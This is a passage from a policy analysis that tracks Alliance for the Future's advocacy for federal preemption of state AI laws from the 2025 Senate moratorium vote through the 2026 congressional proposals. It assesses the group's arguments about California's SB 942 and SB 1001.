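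The deal lasted about a day. On Monday, Blackburn said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". In the statement, quoted in Hendrix's *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (2025), she added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. So she objected to preemption without a federal replacement, not to preemption itself.

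### The vote

Blackburn and Cantwell then offered an amendment whose operative text was "Strike section 40012." The amendment would remove both the moratorium and the $500 million. According to the log in the Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025), Cruz spoke about AI at 4:04 a.m., voting began at 4:09, and by 4:24 the Senate had adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against striking the moratorium. The log doesn't include his reason. He also voted against the whole budget bill later that morning, so his earlier vote is weak evidence that he supported the moratorium.

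The 99 votes are not much better as a measure of opposition, because Cruz's was one of them. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Cruz, who had withdrawn the compromise, said it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. The Hill, as cited in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, reported him saying on the Senate floor that a good number of senators would rather avoid a vote on the moratorium. Once the moratorium was sure to lose, a senator who favored it gained nothing by voting for it, and doing so would have let a future opponent accuse them of siding with technology companies against children.

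The real division was probably close to even. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strike the moratorium, they needed four Republicans. Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Ron Johnson and Rand Paul had all opposed it, which makes 51. Without Blackburn the vote would have been 50 to 50, and a tied amendment fails, as several others did that night, so her change of mind may well have decided the outcome. Two more Republicans, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, had voiced concerns, so Cruz's "easily" is doubtful. But even Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media and had campaigned against the measure, said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived".

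The Senate passed the budget bill without the moratorium at noon, 51 to 50, and the House accepted the Senate's version on July 3.

### AFTF's response

AFTF called the vote "a serious loss for American innovation". Its *After Reconciliation* said the Senate had chosen "fragmentation over coherence", thanked the lawmakers who had supported preemption, and promised to keep working for a national framework. It also described the provision more accurately than AFTF had in May. It said the measure would have stopped states from "singling out artificial intelligence", and did not suggest that this applied only to new laws.

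Some lawmakers had worried that states would be unable to protect minors online. AFTF replied that the proposed language had "already addressed" this, because it explicitly preserved child welfare rules "that apply regardless of the technology used". This reply is fair for a general law against child abuse or a negligence suit under common law. But only the compromise listed child safety among its named examples. That version also included the burden test, and Cruz had withdrawn it before the vote.

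More than 130 organizations had explained the difficulty in a joint letter on June 30. Many recent child-safety laws respond to problems that algorithms and AI created, so "they burden AI systems by design", according to the letter as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The coalition overstated one point when it said states would have to prove that a law passed the test, since the exemption doesn't specify who has to prove what. But its main argument is sound. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* gives the example of a New York proposal to make chatbot companies provide suicide hotline information when self-harm comes up. That bill singles out chatbots, so by AFTF's own account of the provision, a state bound by it could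 not have enforced such a law.

AFTF could have argued that general laws protect children well enough and that states don't need special rules for chatbots. This is a substantive position that follows from the group's manifesto. Saying that the text already addressed the concern avoids that argument, because the people concerned wanted the kind of law the moratorium would have blocked.

AFTF also compared AI to aviation, writing that nobody would expect each state to set its own standards for "aviation safety or nuclear research". States don't set those standards because the federal government does. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and can ground a plane it considers unsafe. The moratorium would have created no such standards or regulator for AI. The comparison is also awkward for a group that opposes new agencies and licensing schemes, since aviation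 safety depends on both.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 would have been a better precedent. It stopped states from regulating fares and routes while the federal government was giving up its own control of them, so Congress preempted state rules without replacing them with federal ones. But the act left federal safety regulation intact, and much of what states were trying to do about AI in 2025 concerned safety and discrimination rather than prices.

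AFTF's case also gets little help from the countries it praised for "building coherent national strategies": the United Kingdom, South Korea and Singapore. None has a federal system like the American one, so they had no comparable state laws to displace. South Korea had also just passed a national AI law that puts binding duties on companies.

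## AFTF's support for federal preemption since the defeat

Within three months of the Senate vote, AFTF had endorsed another Cruz proposal, the SANDBOX Act, which he introduced in September 2025. Under the act, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run a waiver process for AI developers. A developer held back by a federal rule could ask for a waiver while testing or launching a product, subject to safeguards against fraud and risks to health and public safety.

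AFTF's endorsement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*, alongside statements from Meta, Microsoft and others. AFTF wrote that "the bill helps avoid a patchwork of state laws" by creating a consistent national approach. It is hard to see how it would do so, since the committee describes relief from "outdated or inflexible federal rules" and doesn't mention state ones. A company that got a waiver from a federal rule on diagnostic software would still have to obey every state law that applied to the software. The American Innovators Network, a start-up group, was more careful in the same release, saying that Congress needed a national framework to prevent a patchwork and that steps such as this bill would help to establish American leadership.

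### Two California laws

That September, the Justice Department and the National Economic Council were also asking the public for examples of state laws that burden the national economy. AFTF replied on September 15 with *AFTF's Comment on State Laws Having Adverse Effects* (2025), the most specific case it has made for preemption. AFTF named two state laws in the comment, both from California, after naming none in its May statement.

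SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, covers generative AI systems that produce images, video or audio. Each provider must give the public a free tool that shows whether its system created or altered a piece of content. It must also attach durable information about the content's origin. When AFTF wrote, the law was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but California later postponed it to August 2, 2026.

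SB 1001, the bot disclosure law, had been in force since 2019. It forbids using a bot to communicate with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote.

According to AFTF, laws like these affect the whole country because they apply whenever someone in California uses the product, wherever the company is based. Almost every national product has Californian users, and maintaining a separate version for them usually costs more than giving everyone the Californian version. So a user in Ohio gets a product built to rules that Ohio's legislature never considered.

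This is plausible for SB 942, since a company that already marks its image generator's output for Californians has little reason to remove the marks for everyone else. But AFTF exaggerated the law's reach when it said SB 942 applies to "any provider whose system is accessed in the state". The law covers only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, which excludes most of the small developers AFTF says it worries about.

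The argument also fits badly with AFTF's complaint about a patchwork. If companies adopt California's rule everywhere, they are following one rule. The "fifty different standards" AFTF warned of would arise only if other states wrote incompatible rules, and AFTF didn't cite a provenance law from any other state. A better objection is that California's legislators are deciding a national question although they answer only to Californians. AFTF touched on this when it said such rules spread without any deliberate choice by Congress, but it spent more of the comment on costs.

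### The intent requirement in SB 1001

AFTF's complaint about SB 1001 is much weaker. AFTF described the law's intent requirement accurately but then ignored it, writing that the law's "trigger is communication with a person in California".

SB 1001 doesn't apply to an Ohio bank whose website chatbot is labeled as an automated assistant, even if the chatbot talks to Californians every day, because the bank isn't trying to pass it off as a person. The law could apply to a company that gives its sales bot a human name and an invented life story so that customers will trust it and buy.

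A cautious lawyer might still advise labeling every bot, because a court could infer intent from a human-sounding name. In that case, AFTF is probably right that companies would use the label nationwide. But a label costs little, whereas AFTF warned of redesigned systems, retrained staff and a "chilling effect" on communications. It gave no example of a company that had experienced any of these in the law's first six years.

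SB 1001 is also fairly close to what AFTF's manifesto recommends, which is to ban harmful acts rather than tools. The law singles out bots, so it isn't technology-neutral, but what it forbids is deception. A company that is honest about its bots can use as many as it likes.

### The federal baseline

AFTF asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to work with the Commerce Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on "a national baseline for AI provenance and disclosure". The baseline would preempt inconsistent state obligations, and the FTC would confirm that a company meeting it does not need a separate policy for each state. AFTF also wanted the Justice Department to prioritize cases where state rules force companies to redesign products nationwide.

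This was more concrete than anything AFTF had asked for before. In May, it left federal standards for Congress to write during the pause. After the Senate vote, it called for "baseline standards and consistent rules" but didn't say what they should cover. By September, it had picked a subject and the agencies to handle it.

A labeling rule for AI-generated images regulates AI specifically, which the manifesto says nobody can feasibly do. AFTF can partly answer this. Its proposal used existing agencies, consistent with the manifesto's objection to new ones, and a labeling rule is far narrower than a rule about AI in general. A group that would prefer no rule can also reasonably prefer one federal rule to fifty state rules.

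However, AFTF said in the same comment that it was unclear whether the systems SB 942 requires "could even be made practical". If they can't, a federal agency would face the same problem unless its baseline demanded much less than California does. AFTF did not say what the baseline should require. It may have wanted a workable national labeling rule, or a very light one that would mainly displace California's.

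An agency can override state law only with authority that Congress has given it, and AFTF didn't identify a statute that would let the FTC do this.

### The comment to the White House science office

On October 23, Alliance for the Future (2025) answered a similar request from OSTP, which had asked what regulations were holding AI back. AFTF called the lack of a national framework the "single greatest barrier" and asked OSTP to work toward preemption of "state laws that restrict AI deployment". AFTF proposed no time limit. "Deployment" here covers most of what states had legislated on, such as an employer's use of AI to assess job interviews.

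The other requests were mostly about federal policy. AFTF wanted more government datasets opened for AI training, faster federal purchasing, a single "playbook" to replace overlapping agency guidance, updates to rules written before AI existed, and quicker permits for data centers. It also asked NIST to focus on "practical, innovation-friendly guardrails" instead of "speculative or overly restrictive risk frameworks". This request is easier to reconcile with the manifesto than a binding FTC rule is, because NIST's AI guidance is voluntary for private companies.

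### The defense bill and the executive order

Republicans in Congress tried again that November. House leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, according to Alvarez's (2025) critical report, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Trump publicly backed the push a day after the first reports. More than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress opposing it, and Congress left it out of the bill, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*.

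On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at preempting state AI regulation. A draft had leaked in November, and the White House apparently held it back while Congress considered a moratorium, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

The order relies on agency action and funding conditions, as Alston & Bird's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Aiming to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025) explains, and does not itself preempt any state law. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some BEAD money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The BEAD restriction resembles Cruz's funding condition of June 2025, but it covers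 only "non-deployment" funds, meaning money a state doesn't need to build its broadband networks.

The order also calls for legislation to create a national standard. Goodwin (2025) notes that this legislation would exempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own purchase and use of AI.

Searches turned up no AFTF statement on the defense bill or the order. AFTF asked the Justice Department in September to prioritize certain cases, but that was three months before the order, so it wasn't a comment on the order.

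### A "targeted, temporary" pause

On January 28, 2026, AFTF and 42 other organizations sent Congress a joint letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asking for an approach that "temporarily preempts certain state laws and regulations specific to artificial intelligence". Siefring signed for AFTF. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* describes the approach as "targeted, temporary".

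AFTF seems to have been asking for less than a ten-year pause on nearly all state AI laws. It referred to "a short term pause on certain state specific regimes", which would be a strange way to describe ten years. The two adjectives describing the new request don't establish that it was smaller, because AFTF had used the same ones for the ten-year pause in May 2025, and neither the letter nor AFTF's explanation lists the laws that Congress should preempt or says for how long. AFTF had also stopped saying that the pause would apply only to new laws.

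AFTF argued that Congress has "often" used temporary preemption to give itself time to write durable rules, but it gave no example. The obvious one is the Internet Tax Freedom Act, the model for the original moratorium. Congress repeatedly extended that act and made it permanent in 2016, which gives states reason to doubt that a temporary bar on enforcing their AI laws would end.

The signatories said that state rules raise prices for consumers but gave no figure. Two months earlier, one of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), had published an estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt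 AI. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what companies spend to comply with state laws.

### The White House framework

By March 2026, AFTF had stopped mentioning the pause. In its undated statement *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI*, AFTF praised a framework "announced today". The White House released its National Policy Framework on March 20, 2026, so the statement probably dates from then.

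The framework recommends to Congress that states should not regulate AI development, unduly burden lawful uses of AI, or penalize developers when someone else uses their models to break the law, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States could still enforce generally applicable child-protection laws, including against AI-generated sexual abuse material. The White House also advised Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

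AFTF called this "a serious effort" to protect people from real harms and not "speculative or imaginary" ones. It didn't discuss individual provisions, but several closely match its manifesto, such as the protection for developers, which follows the reasoning of the manifesto's C++ example. The framework also fits the manifesto better than AFTF's own September proposal did, because much of it limits what governments may do to AI companies, while a provenance baseline would have put a duty on those companies.

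AFTF then signed a second joint letter, which Independent Women (2026) published on March 24. The signatories urged Congress to "adopt the President's national AI framework". They accepted that states have a role in enforcing laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, but did not describe preemption as temporary. In ten months, AFTF had moved from supporting a pause, with federal rules left for later, to supporting a national policy that would itself set the limits on state law.

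### Who signed in 2026

Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz were on the Senate committee's 2025 list of supporters, but no technology company or venture capital firm signed either 2026 letter in its own name. Most of the signatories are free-market, conservative or consumer groups. Eleven of the 43 in January were state or regional think tanks, such as the Mackinac Center in Michigan and the Pelican Institute in Louisiana. These think tanks work largely on state policy, but they asked Congress to override the states.

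The companies were probably still interested. Firms often leave this kind of letter to their trade associations, and CCIA, NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association all signed in January. The letters show AFTF's allies more clearly than the 2025 list did, because AFTF twice signed a shared text with Americans for Prosperity and largely the same partners.

The March letter had 32 signatures, 28 of them from organizations that had also signed the January letter. R Street, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and CCIA were among those that signed only in January. This doesn't mean they opposed the White House framework, which CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed on the day of its release, although he warned that an overly restrictive approach could invite legal challenge.

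### Preemption in Congress in late 2026

The main House proposals of 2026 would preempt less than the moratorium would have. On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a broad AI bill for public comment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. California could presumably still enforce SB 1001, which governs how people use bots. It is less clear whether the draft would bar SB 942, which regulates what developers build.

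On July 23 the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties increase with the developer's size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- Every covered developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks, and must report critical safety incidents.
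- Large developers must also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit.
- The very largest must also retain a licensed outside organization to assess their safety measures continuously.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers, which are catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It targets laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. AFTF's two examples, SB 942 and SB 1001, deal with other matters, so the bill would apparently leave them in force.

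Neither Obernolte's announcement of the draft nor his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions AFTF. AFTF's position on the two proposals is unknown.

The administration, meanwhile, continued to pursue preemption without Congress. On July 1 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Whether it has that authority is also the main legal doubt about AFTF's baseline. By then Colorado had replaced its act with a weaker one based on notices to consumers, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued but before any court had ruled. Connecticut, by contrast, passed a broad AI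 law, which its governor signed despite CCIA's request for a veto.

Congress has still not passed a preemption law. In September, some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Democrats then won the November elections and will control both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Any bill that has not passed by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

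Trahan has already changed her position on the FRONTIER Act, publishing a new summary on November 19 in which she calls for "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it is more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast. AFTF had asked for the opposite in its comment to the Justice Department, proposing that meeting the federal baseline be enough in every state. Under floor preemption, California could keep a stricter rule, and if AFTF is right about how Californian rules spread, companies would continue to apply it nationwide.
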